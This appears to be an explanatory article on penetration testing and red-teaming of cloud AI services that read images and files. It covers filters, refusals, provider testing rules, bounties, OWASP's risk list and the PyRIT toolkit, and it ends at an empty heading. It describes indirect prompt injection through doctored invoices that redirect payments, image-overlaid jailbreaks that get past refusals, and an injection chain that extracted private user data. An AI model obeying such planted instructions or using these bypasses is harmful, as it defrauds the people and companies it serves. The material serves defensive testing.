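# Penetration testing of cloud generative AI services, and the limits of content filters for images and files

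## What happens to an image sent to a cloud AI service

A penetration test is a limited, simulated attack that the owner of a computer system commissions to find and repair weaknesses. Security firms have long tested networks and websites this way, and more recently they have adapted the tests to cloud AI services. These services are generative models that a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft runs on its own machines, along with storage, filters and tools, and that customers use over the internet. Many accept photographs and documents as well as typed text, using a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text. Attackers can therefore send images as well as typed text, and testers want to know whether the protections that stop harmful or hostile text still work when the same material arrives as a picture.

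Suppose a company builds an assistant for its accounts department on a cloud AI service. A clerk photographs a paper invoice or forwards a picture that a supplier has emailed. The assistant reads the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account, then drafts a payment in the accounting system. Four parties are involved: the provider, the company (the provider's customer), the clerk, and the supplier, who has no account on the service but decides what appears on the invoice.

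Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a training page for administrators, divides the security work between provider and customer. The provider secures the buildings and the hosting of the model, and supplies built-in safeguards such as content filtering. The customer is responsible for its data, for who may log in and for how it configures the service. The page also lists prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions to manipulate the model, among the customer's responsibilities. Microsoft notes elsewhere that a provider may let customers configure some of its own controls, so the division is less clear in practice.

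### From the upload to the input filter

The company's software sends a secret key with the image, and the provider's servers first check the key to identify where the request comes from. The provider controls that check, while the company decides which programs hold a key and which employees can open the assistant.

The service may then store the image. According to OpenAI's guides and Anthropic's *Vision* page, a customer can put the image's bytes in the request, give a web address where the service can fetch it, or upload the file beforehand and refer to it by an identifier. The choice affects security, because whoever runs the site at a web address controls what the service receives when it fetches the image. Microsoft keeps uploaded files encrypted in the customer's own part of its cloud, where the customer can delete them at any time. Any malware scan fits best at this stage, while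 the file is still a string of bytes.

The service then decodes the file, unpacking the compressed JPEG or PNG into a grid of coloured pixels. Anthropic's models receive no metadata (the notes on camera, date or place that a phone writes into a photograph), and OpenAI's models process neither metadata nor the original file name. The service also shrinks large pictures. Anthropic reduces them to the largest size that keeps the proportions and stays within its limits on the longer edge and on the number of tokens, the units in which the model takes in its input. Anthropic's standard tier reduces a photograph of 2000 × 1500 pixels to 1269 × 952, while its newer models take the same photograph at full size. The provider sets these limits, but the customer can choose a level of detail at OpenAI, or ask Anthropic to reject an oversized image instead of shrinking it.

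The shrinking matters for an invoice because letters 24 pixels tall in that photograph end up about 15 pixels tall. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, measured how such a loss affects Qwen3-VL-8B, a small openly available model. At 15 pixels the model could transcribe the relevant words for 84% of questions, but its answers straight from the image were less accurate than answers from its own transcript until the letters were 24 pixels tall. Larger commercial models may well do better. A tester still has to check what the model can use after resizing, which is not the same as what a clerk can read on the screen.

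The input filter comes next. A content filter is a component outside the model that checks the meaning of inputs and outputs and can block or flag them. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a set of classification models that run alongside the main model and examine both the prompt and the reply. If they block a prompt, the customer's software receives an error. The provider builds and runs the classifiers. Microsoft allows customers to configure the filters for each deployment of a model, but they need its approval to switch some of them off. According to Microsoft, default filtering for models that accept images varies by model and provider, so the company behind the invoice assistant cannot assume that one model's protection applies to another.

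If Microsoft's content filter is down or too slow, the request goes through without it, and the only sign is an error message inside an otherwise normal response. The failure may go unnoticed unless the customer's code checks for that message.

### How a picture becomes tokens

Before a language model processes typed text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a long list of numbers called an embedding. The model uses the sequence of embeddings to predict the next token. An image must also be converted into embeddings, of the same length as those used for text, before the model can process it.

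*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design of a vision-language model. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors x₁ … x_N, and a projector maps each x to a vector z of the length the language model requires. The language model then receives z₁ … z_N together with the embeddings of the typed text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes a common encoder design, which cuts the image into square patches, flattens the pixels of each patch into a row of numbers, and converts that row into a vector. The vectors then exchange information, so the vector for a patch that holds the left half of a letter also carries some information about the right half in the neighboring patch.

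*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Its encoder takes an image of 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 × 14, which makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens. Each token covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels, enough for several small letters. Other designs first cut a large picture into tiles, often 448 × 448 pixels, and encode each tile separately. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) points out that patches in different tiles then cannot exchange information inside the encoder.

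The commercial services publish little about this process beyond how they count image tokens, which they disclose mostly because they charge by the token. Anthropic counts one visual token for every block of 28 × 28 pixels, so the invoice photograph at full size uses 72 × 54 = 3,888 tokens. OpenAI's current models use blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and bill 1.2 tokens for each. Customers cannot choose or inspect the encoder or the projector.

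The vision-language model doesn't need separate optical character recognition (OCR) software to transcribe the invoice's words, though a customer may add it. The model receives the image as visual tokens, which "enter the decoder as ordinary input embeddings", as *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) puts it in describing a document-reading model. The decoder is the language model, so it receives the company's standing instructions, the picture of the invoice and the clerk's question as one sequence. Markers can show where each part begins, but the model learned in training how to interpret them, and nothing in the mechanism prevents words in the picture from steering the answer. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, reports that language models often struggle to distinguish system-level instructions from user data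 even when everything is text.

Some findings suggest that models process pictured words much like typed ones. Shi blocked the flow of information from the evidence to the answer one layer at a time. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, the answer drew on pictured text between layers 14 and 30 and on typed text between layers 12 and 28. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) found that the components that transcribe text from images overlap with those that look up and copy typed text, but Baek and colleagues (2025) had earlier judged the two groups to be qualitatively distinct.

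Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, compared a model's internal activity on photographs with and without the writing in them, identified the directions in that activity that the writing accounted for, and removed those directions while the model ran. Reading accuracy fell by 44 to 75 percentage points across the four small models in their comparison. Removing directions learned from everyday photographs also lowered accuracy at reading infographics, by 18 to 72 points, which suggests a shared route for text of quite different appearance. The route starts at different depths in different models. Those that take in the whole image at the input were most sensitive to the removal in early layers, while Qwen's models, which feed visual features into several layers, were usually most sensitive in later ones.

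Models still handle text in an image somewhat less well than typed text. The instruction-tuned models in Shi's test scored 7 to 14 points lower when they answered from an image than from their own transcript of it. But *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that the gap nearly disappears when the type is large and clean, as much of it is on a printed invoice.

A model might read an instruction in an image without following it. Bullwinkel and colleagues, however, tested a vision-language model that usually refused to produce illegal content when asked in typed text, but often complied when the malicious instructions were overlaid on an image. This shows that text in an image can affect a model as typed text does, and sometimes more strongly. The researchers don't name the model or report how often it complied, so the case doesn't show how common this is.

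### Tools, the output filter and the reply

If the customer has switched on tools, the language model can request an action before it answers, such as a search in the company's supplier list, and receive the result as further input. One such tool is a code sandbox, an isolated computer in which the service runs code and opens uploaded files. OpenAI's Code Interpreter automatically copies any file in the model's input into the sandbox. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, code in the sandbox can crop, zoom or rotate an image and read individual pixels. This gives the image a second route to the model, so zooming in may recover detail lost in resizing. If the copy is the original file, code could also read the metadata that the encoder never received.

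OpenAI maintains the isolation of the sandbox. The company deploying the assistant decides whether it has a sandbox, and that company alone controls the connection to its accounting system. Filters can also cover traffic between the assistant and its tools, but not always by default. Microsoft offers checks at four points: the user's input, the request to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checks exist only for agents (assistants that act through tools) and are still in preview. If an agent has its own controls, they replace those of the underlying model, so if they omit the tool checks, tool traffic passes unexamined however strict the model's settings are.

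The output filter then checks the model's reply, with control split the same way as for the input filter. If the service streams the reply piece by piece, the user may have read the beginning before the filter stops the rest. The company's software receives the reply as text, and the company decides what happens to it, such as whether a drafted payment goes out immediately or waits for the clerk's approval.

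### Scanner, filter and refusal

Test reports sometimes say that "the safeguards" blocked or missed an image, which is too vague to act on because the phrase can refer to three unrelated mechanisms. A malware scanner looks for known or suspicious byte patterns in a file, while a content filter judges the file's meaning and does not check whether it could infect a computer. Refusal is the model's own trained tendency to decline a request, with no separate component involved. The two vendors' guides give examples of a block and a refusal. OpenAI's system blocks the submission of CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and Anthropic's models refuse to name people in photographs.

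A malware scanner will correctly pass a photograph of an invoice that includes a printed instruction for the assistant to change the payee, because the file is a valid JPEG. This result doesn't show how well the content filter works. A file with malicious code hidden after the image data may get past the scanner and still decode into a harmless picture, leaving the filter nothing to detect. In that case the scanner has failed, and the next program to open the file may be at risk, but the failure isn't evidence of how the service handles harmful content.

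A filter block and a model refusal are easier to confuse, because the user sees a failed request either way, but they leave different traces. If the model itself politely declines, the request must have reached it, so the input filter either let the request through or flagged it without blocking. A tester who records this as a success for the filter is mistaken. If the service returns a filter error, the test doesn't show what the model would have done, and a customer who later loosens the filter may be surprised by the result. A harmful request that the input filter misses doesn't always produce a harmful reply, since the model may refuse and the output filter may catch what it writes.

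The filter and the model's refusals are separate mechanisms, but their failures may be correlated. Developers train both classifiers and models on examples, and a type of input that was rare in one training set could well have been rare in the other. A filter miss is therefore a good reason to test whether the model refuses the same material, but it doesn't show whether the model will.

### The hostile user and the hostile document

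So far "attack" has covered two different situations. In the first, the user is the attacker. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce something its rules forbid. Microsoft's documentation calls this a user prompt attack and includes attempts to break the application developer's rules. For example, a clerk who gets the invoice assistant to write a threatening letter has jailbroken it.

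Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its developer did not intend. SC Media, a security trade publication, uses the standard distinction from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. Injection is direct when it comes in the user's own input, and indirect when it is in documents or data the system processes. Direct injection overlaps a good deal with jailbreaking, but the term describes how an attack works, while jailbreaking describes what the attack obtains. For example, a clerk who persuades the assistant to ignore the company's spending limit has injected a prompt without producing anything a content filter would flag as harmful.

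With indirect injection, the user is innocent and may be the victim. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message with hidden instructions, the assistant follows them, and the person who asked for a summary gets a malicious link. In the invoice case, the supplier or somebody posing as the supplier prints the instructions on the invoice. The clerk photographs it in good faith and passes every access check, because she is who she says she is.

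A filter for hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm will not flag a sentence about a bank account. The model has no forbidden request to refuse either, since updating payment details may be its job. The problem is the source of the instruction, which cannot be identified from the wording. Microsoft therefore lists indirect attacks as a separate category, and requires developers to mark which part of the input is a document before the detector can work.

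### Penetration test, AI red teaming and benchmark

In a penetration test, a tester checks whether an attacker could get in and do damage. A document called the rules of engagement defines what the tester may do, to which systems, and when to stop. The tester then delivers a list of findings, each with the steps to reproduce it and a proposed repair. For the invoice assistant, the test would cover keys, storage, the link to the accounting system, and whether a doctored invoice can redirect a payment.

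AI red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system for security failures and harmful output. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it aims to emulate real-world attacks on whole systems, but they also play ordinary users who encounter failures by accident. By October 2024, Microsoft's team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. A red team may discover a kind of harm that nobody had thought to look for, and it then also develops a new way to test for it.

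A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule. It usually tests a model by itself and produces a score for comparing models or versions. But Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a benchmark can measure only harms that somebody has already defined. A benchmark of a thousand doctored invoices could show that one model follows planted instructions half as often as another, but it would not uncover a storage folder that the company left open to the public.

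Penetration testing and AI red teaming overlap more in practice than their definitions suggest. SC Media distinguishes sharply between penetration tests, which examine code and infrastructure, and AI red teaming, which also covers the model's training. Few customers of a cloud service could commission a review of the training, since the provider keeps that process private. They may not need one, because in the experience of Bullwinkel and colleagues, simple manual techniques often work as well as methods that require full access to the model. Many commercial engagements therefore combine the two practices and work through the same interface that the clerk uses. But that interface connects to machines the company does not own, so the company's consent alone does not determine what a tester may send to them.

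## What cloud providers allow testers to do

The company that runs the invoice assistant can let a tester attack its own code, accounts and data, but not the provider's model, content filters or code sandbox, which other customers also use. A tester therefore needs an agreement with the company and also has to follow the provider's published conditions. Together these make up the rules of engagement, which affect the results because the tester can gather evidence only in ways they permit.

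### Microsoft's rules

As of July 2026, Microsoft's *Security Testing Rules of Engagement* apply to anyone who tests products, services or infrastructure that Microsoft owns or manages, including its AI services. Customers can test what they run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, without asking Microsoft first. Under Microsoft's guide to such tests, a hired tester needs explicit written authorisation from the owner of the resources, which Microsoft won't grant on a customer's behalf.

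Microsoft encourages testers to try to "break out of AI system boundaries", which includes bypassing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. Testers may also create trial accounts to find out whether one customer can reach another's data. They may try to escape from the shared containers in which Azure runs different customers' code, as long as they stop once they succeed and report the weakness. Microsoft doesn't mention content filters by name here, but it encourages attempts to bypass the restrictions on AI models, which a customer could reasonably take to include the filters.

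Microsoft also encourages customers to test their own security alerts with the EICAR test file, a harmless standard text string that antivirus products report as malware by convention. A tester could put this file in the invoice assistant's upload folder, inside the company's own tenant (the part of Microsoft's cloud set aside for one customer), and check whether the security staff get an alert. The tester knows when the file arrived and can see the company's alerts, so they can easily tell whether the test triggered one.

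Microsoft forbids testers to extract training data, system logs or a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). They may not attempt denial of service, which means overloading a service until its users can't reach it, or run automated tests that generate "excessive traffic", for which Microsoft gives no numerical threshold. Once testers have shown that a weakness exists, they may not use it further, for example to list internal files, collect passwords or move on to neighbouring machines. A tester who accidentally comes across somebody else's data must stop, notify Microsoft and delete the data.

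Microsoft doesn't allow anyone to use its services for phishing (sending deceptive messages to trick people), and its Azure guide lists this among the acts that no authorisation can make acceptable. A tester who recreates the invoice attack by posing as a supplier and emailing a doctored invoice to an unsuspecting clerk through Microsoft's cloud could break this rule, even if the clerk's employer has consented. Uploading the invoice from a test account is safer, but it doesn't test whether the clerk would notice that something was wrong.

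Microsoft may also interrupt an attack in progress, even if it is part of a valid test, and Azure's automated abuse detection sometimes flags legitimate testing. If requests suddenly fail, the tester has to find out whether the content filter blocked them or Microsoft cut off the test.

### AWS and Google Cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is less clear about tests of AI. According to AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* page, customers may test their own AWS infrastructure without prior approval if they use services on a permitted list. A 2024 copy of the list, in AWS re:Post's *Penetration testing for Amazon API Gateway and AWS Lambda functions*, included virtual servers and databases but not Bedrock, the service through which AWS offers AI models from several developers. AWS may have added Bedrock since then, but this is unconfirmed.

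At least one part of AWS treats the list of permitted services as exclusive. In *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer*, AWS refuses all customer penetration tests of its call-centre service and points out that the service is not on the list. If AWS applies the same reasoning to Bedrock, a customer could test the software around the model but not the service that delivers it.

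A support page quoted in 2024 on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, set a broader restriction, barring customers from assessing AWS services themselves, as opposed to the resources in their own accounts. It is unclear whether this bar still applies. The *Vulnerability Reporting* page doesn't mention it, and AWS promises there not to take legal action over good-faith research into flaws in its services. But the page refers customers to a separate testing policy, which may still contain the bar. AWS encourages researchers to submit their planned methods for review, and a company that wants to test Bedrock would be wise to do so.

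Testing the content filter may also breach AWS's Responsible AI Policy, which forbids customers to "intentionally circumvent safety filters" and states no exception for testers. The policy covers other developers' models on AWS's platform as well as its own. AWS gives its vulnerability policy precedence over any conflicting terms, but that policy protects research into security flaws, and AWS might not regard a filter's failure to catch a violent picture as a security flaw.

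According to Google's *Cloud Security FAQ*, customers don't have to contact the company before penetration testing their own projects, provided the tests affect only those projects and follow the acceptable use policy. That policy forbids customers to test Google's services "to find limitations or vulnerabilities, or to evade filtering capabilities" unless their agreement expressly permits it. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* also forbids circumventing safety filters, although Google may make exceptions on scientific, educational and some other grounds.

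If the invoice assistant ran on Google Cloud, a tester could be fairly sure they had permission to check the company's keys and storage. Before sending pictures designed to get past Google's filter, they would need to read the contract more closely. The doctored invoice falls between these two cases, because the weakness comes as much from the company's decision to let the assistant change payment details as from the model's behaviour.

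These differences could also distort comparisons between providers. Under their published terms, Microsoft clearly encourages testers to attack the restrictions on its AI systems, but AWS and Google may require written permission for the same test. A provider might have more published bypasses partly because it allows more testing.

### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a company's offer to pay outsiders who report weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of their guidance for outside testers in the terms of their bounty and disclosure programmes. These programmes mostly cover conventional security and often exclude harmful output that has no further consequence.

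In late 2025, OpenAI's security programme on Bugcrowd, a platform that manages bounties for companies, offered $200 to $6,500 for most weaknesses and up to $20,000 for the most serious. It excluded jailbreaks, saying that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It also excluded running code inside the sandbox, which is an intended feature. Researchers who believed they had run code outside the sandbox had to include certain system information in their reports to show whether the code was still running inside it.

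OpenAI (2026) launched a separate Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers indirect prompt injection in OpenAI's agents when an attacker's text reliably causes a harmful action or leaks the user's sensitive information. Jailbreaks remain excluded, as do content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable harm. An injection also has to work at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to verify but excludes some dangerous attacks. For example, if an injection hidden in an invoice works one time in five and a dishonest supplier sends ten such invoices, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, assuming the attempts are independent.

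The *Copilot Bounty Program* covers Microsoft's consumer assistant and pays between $100 and $30,000. It generally excludes objectionable content, leaks of the system prompt, and prompt injection that affects only the attacker. Microsoft asks researchers to report weaknesses in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. The program also excludes weaknesses in applications that users have created, which would probably include an invoice assistant that a company built for itself. The company can't count on bounty hunters to find flaws in that assistant and will usually have to commission its own test.

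A test that is excluded from a bounty isn't necessarily forbidden. Microsoft's rules of engagement encourage testers to get round the system prompt, even though its Copilot bounty programme doesn't usually pay for leaks of that prompt. Anthropic's position is harder to interpret. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of its models, but the company welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate email address. Anthropic's bug bounty terms of May 2026 also treat infrastructure and model behaviour separately.

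Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it places around its models. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many questions. Participants must be accepted into the programme, and Anthropic gives them a set of harmful biological questions to test the filters with. OpenAI likewise runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, including biological risks.

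The companies have good reasons for these limits. A researcher can easily get a model to produce many offensive replies, most of which wouldn't lead to a specific fix. But because the companies pay mainly for reports of conventional intrusions and a few grave harms, independent testers have less reason to examine how well an ordinary filter detects hateful or violent images.

### Legal protection for testers

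A tester who gets into a computer system without permission may break the law, even with good intentions. Many providers therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their rules. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing an account. It also leaves open whether trying to get harmful text from a model counts as security research.

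Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage independent safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. OpenAI's Bugcrowd rules partly address this by extending its safe harbour to research on model behaviour, although OpenAI won't pay for the findings. Anthropic promises not to pursue researchers who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow its policy. That policy excludes adversarial testing of models, so someone who jailbreaks one can't be sure that the promise applies.

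HackerOne (2026), another bounty platform, has published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research, which companies can adopt. Common wording would spare researchers from interpreting a different promise for every provider, but it would protect them only from the companies that adopted it.

### Testing one provider under another's rules

Permission from one provider doesn't carry over to another. Noever and McKee (2025), in *Infecting Generative AI With Viruses*, attached the EICAR string to a JPEG image and uploaded it to several AI assistants. They presented the work as an extension of Microsoft's rules of engagement, but they tested services from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as well as Microsoft's Copilot. They mention no permission from any of the other four companies.

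Microsoft's current rules cover only what it owns or manages, and they exclude its subsidiaries LinkedIn, GitHub and Activision Blizzard, which have their own reporting procedures. AWS states that it can't authorise research on a third party's infrastructure and that its safe harbour doesn't bind third parties. Anthropic's disclosure policy also excludes systems that other companies run.

Microsoft has also changed the wording of its rules. Noever and McKee quote an older version in which Microsoft encouraged testing security monitoring and detection, for example by "dropping EICAR". Microsoft now refers to "your tenant's security monitoring and detection systems", and requires testers to carry out all encouraged activities in their own tenant or on assets they are explicitly authorised to test. The older sentence contains no such limit, though the document may have included one elsewhere.

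Even the old sentence gives the study limited support. In it, Microsoft encouraged customers to check whether their monitoring would detect the file. Noever and McKee instead counted a test as successful if they could place the file on a machine hosted by an AI company. They couldn't check whether the company's monitoring detected it, because they had no access to its alerts.

This doesn't prove that they broke the other companies' rules. The EICAR file is harmless, and OpenAI treats code that runs inside its sandbox as normal use of the product. They would still have needed to check each service's terms, because providers may view the same file differently. For example, AWS excludes the deliberate uploading of malware from its disclosure programme and doesn't say on that page whether a harmless test file counts.

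The same problem arises when several companies supply parts of one assistant. If the invoice assistant uses an Anthropic model through Bedrock and connects to another firm's accounting software, the tester has to consider the terms of AWS, Anthropic and the accounting firm. Under OpenAI's safety bounty, researchers who examine connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools, must comply with the terms of any third parties involved.

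### What outsiders cannot see

Even a tester with every necessary permission can see only the reply, any error message and the records in the company's own account, not the provider's internal filter logs. Microsoft expressly forbids testers to extract system logs without authorisation.

A provider may detect something without blocking it, and keep records the tester cannot see. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring* page, automated classifiers look for suspicious activity, and Google may log prompts for further investigation. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page describes similar checks that run after the model has replied. For these checks, AWS keeps all traffic for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, while for most OpenAI models it keeps what its classifiers have flagged. A harmful image could therefore get through without any warning to the tester and still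 trigger an alert at the provider, so the tester can report that the image was not blocked but cannot claim that it went undetected.

Testers also have a limited view of the sandbox. They can run commands and inspect files inside it, but they cannot inspect the host, the underlying machine that keeps it separate from other customers' work. A scanner on the host could examine an uploaded file without leaving a trace inside the sandbox. Noever and McKee acknowledge that they can only speculate about such protections. Their description of how the sandbox is built comes from GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they were testing, and a model's description of its surroundings can be convincing but unreliable.

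Breaking out of the sandbox would reveal more, but the rules require the tester to stop at that point to protect other customers, whose data might be on the same machine. The tester can therefore prove that an escape is possible, but not learn how far a real attacker could go or whether the provider would have noticed in time. Only the provider can answer those questions, and none of these policies commits it to sharing its internal logs with the tester.

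## How the phases of a penetration test change when the target is a model

Security practitioners settled on a rough order of work for penetration tests long before anyone tested language models. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a guide by practitioners for practitioners, has seven stages: agreeing terms with the client, gathering intelligence, threat modelling, vulnerability analysis, exploitation, post-exploitation and reporting. SP 800-115, a 2008 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has four: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The work is much the same in both. The tester agrees the scope, learns about the target, works out who might attack it and how, looks for weaknesses, confirms that they are real and writes them up.

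All of this applies to the invoice assistant, which, like other business software, has a login page, a storage folder and a link to the accounting system. The model complicates the work because the same invoice can produce different replies on different runs. A reply's content can also cause harm even when all the software works as intended. Developers can't fix a model by patching one faulty line, so they have to retrain it or change the settings and software around it.

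### Scoping, reconnaissance and threat modelling

The scope of a conventional test is largely a list of addresses, applications and accounts. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm a failure could cause and working backwards to how an attacker could bring it about. They recommend this because the same model might help one customer with creative writing and summarise patient records for another, where mistakes are far more dangerous. For the invoice assistant, the company would start with a payment to the wrong account and ask which documents, people and settings could lead to one. It still needs the list of addresses, because permission to test depends on who owns each machine.

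The model's capabilities also affect the scope. Larger models can often read encoded text that smaller ones can't, so Bullwinkel and colleagues think testing a small model with advanced encodings would probably waste resources. In their tests of Phi-3, Microsoft's family of small language models, the larger versions generally followed instructions better, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. A company that upgrades the model behind its assistant should therefore review the scope, even if it changes nothing else.

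Reconnaissance normally turns up domain names, open ports and software versions. For a cloud AI service, the tester also wants to know the model's version, the file types it accepts, its tools, its filter settings and its standing instructions. The easiest way to find out is to ask the company. A tester imitating an outsider can question the assistant instead, although its answers may be made up. In one operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues used prompt injection to find the names of internal functions, then planted instructions that made the system write a script to run those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Learning the names did little harm by itself, but the later steps depended on it.

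According to SC Media, OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover hidden context such as standing instructions, to keep passwords out of it, and never to rely on it as the only control. On that view, a tester who extracts the invoice assistant's instructions has found a serious breach mainly if they contain a password, or if the company's spending limit is enforced nowhere else.

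In threat modelling, the tester works out who might attack, what they want and how they could get it. Web security relies heavily on keeping commands separate from data, so that a database, for example, can accept a customer's name as a value and never run it as a command. Respan (2026), a company that sells AI red teaming, points out that a model lacks this separation because it takes in everything as one sequence of tokens. The threat model for the invoice assistant therefore has to include everyone who can write anything it will read, such as suppliers and any employee who can edit a stored note. Respan also warns that an injection can persist in an assistant's long-term memory and affect later sessions, so deleting the doctored invoice after a test may not remove its effects.

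A model can cause harm without an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues have tested chatbots by playing users in distress, and they think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user encounters it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose. In the accounts department, the assistant might misread one digit of an account number on a blurred photograph. The money would then go to the wrong account, even with no attacker and no fault in the code.

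### What the frameworks contribute

Testers can draw on several public frameworks at this stage. One is ATLAS, a catalogue of tactics and techniques for attacking AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It complements ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. Each ATLAS technique has an identifier, so if two firms test the invoice assistant a year apart, the company can see whether they tried the same techniques.

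NIST's AI 100-2 defines terms for attacks on machine learning and classifies the attacks by stage of the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This helps a tester state the assumptions behind a test, for example that the attacker could submit invoices but could not see the model's weights.

OWASP publishes two guides to testing procedure. According to Respan, the GenAI Red Teaming Guide has phases for the model, its implementation, the whole system and its behaviour at runtime. The AI Testing Guide covers reliability, fairness, privacy and compliance as well as security. An assistant that misreads invoices from one country's suppliers far more often than other invoices could pass a test for intrusions alone, but a test of reliability and fairness should catch the problem.

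OWASP's best-known contribution is its list of the ten main risks to applications built on large language models (LLMs). OWASP (2026) published the latest edition, the Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, on August 3. Prompt injection ranks first, disclosure of sensitive information second, and excessive agency third. Excessive agency means giving an assistant more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. The rest, in order, are supply chain, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling.

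Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. Invicti, a web security company, considers this change of method the main news of the edition. The vote still counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project's leaders worried that one noisy year of data could override practitioners' judgement. They considered a one-quarter weight enough to move a risk by a tier when the vote and the data differ widely.

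The vote and the incident data differ widely on prompt injection, which would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, because it would also be low if attackers seldom used prompt injection or if people seldom reported it to databases designed for software flaws. Bug bounties that exclude many injections could also lower the count. Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, and it finished seventh.

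The ranking therefore works better as a checklist than as a guide to how likely each failure is in a particular product. Respan suggests naming the feature that makes each risk possible, working out what access each test needs, and reporting untested risks as untested. In the invoice assistant, uploads make prompt injection possible, and the accounting link could make excessive agency a risk. A tester working from outside can't properly check for poisoned training data, and a report that doesn't say so could falsely reassure the company. Because the assistant can take actions, the tester should also consult OWASP's separate list for agents.

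Respan reports that OWASP put cross-modal attacks, which hide instructions in an image or audio file, under prompt injection because adding narrow categories would have fragmented the list. This makes sense for a list of risks, since the model follows a planted instruction whether it arrives as text or in a file. But it also allows a report to say the tester checked for prompt injection when they tried only typed text. The report should state which kinds of input the tester used. It should also give the edition of the list, because "LLM06" meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in this one.

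### Automating the tests with PyRIT

A tester can often find a known software flaw by comparing a version number with a published list. There is no complete list of the wordings that might mislead a model, so the tester has to try many of them and judge the replies. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source toolkit that Microsoft's AI red team wrote to do this on a large scale.

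The 2024 version has six kinds of component. A dataset supplies test prompts, or templates for them. Converters change the form of a prompt. Some respell or encode the text, others use a language model to translate or rephrase it, and one puts it into an image. A target delivers the result, usually through a connection to a model. A target can also send an email or add text to a web page that a model may read later, which suits attacks that reach the model through third-party content. A scorer judges the reply, and memory stores the original prompt, the converted version and the response. An orchestrator runs the other components in order.

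The simplest orchestrator converts each prompt and sends it. A more elaborate one gives an objective to a second language model, which writes a message, receives the target's reply and tries again. Lopez Munoz and colleagues say such an attack can use half a dozen models.

The scorer can be a fixed rule, a conventional classifier or another generative model, and it can return a yes or no, a number or a category. A poor scorer will produce wrong results however good the attacks are. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models work well as judges for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where the team has relied on human experts. The invoice test is easier to score, because a few lines of code can compare the account number in the drafted payment with the one in the supplier's record. That rule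 would still miss an assistant that drafts the right payment and then tells the clerk to send the money elsewhere.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated PyRIT on Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot over ten increasingly difficult levels. An automated attacker built on GPT-4o obtained the passwords for levels 1 to 4. This shows that the components work together, but it is weaker evidence about commercial services, where success is seldom as easy to recognise as a password.

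Lopez Munoz and colleagues also report that the red team has used PyRIT in more than 100 operations. This is hard to reconcile with Bullwinkel and colleagues' count of over 80 operations by October 2024, unless the figure of 100 refers to products.

Only one of the eight targets listed in 2024 accepted images, although users can write their own targets. For the invoice assistant, the tester should probably write one that uses the clerk's upload page. Connecting directly to the model would be simpler, but it would bypass the company's instructions, its accounting system and any filters the company has added, so the test would not cover the product the company uses.

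### What conventional scanners test

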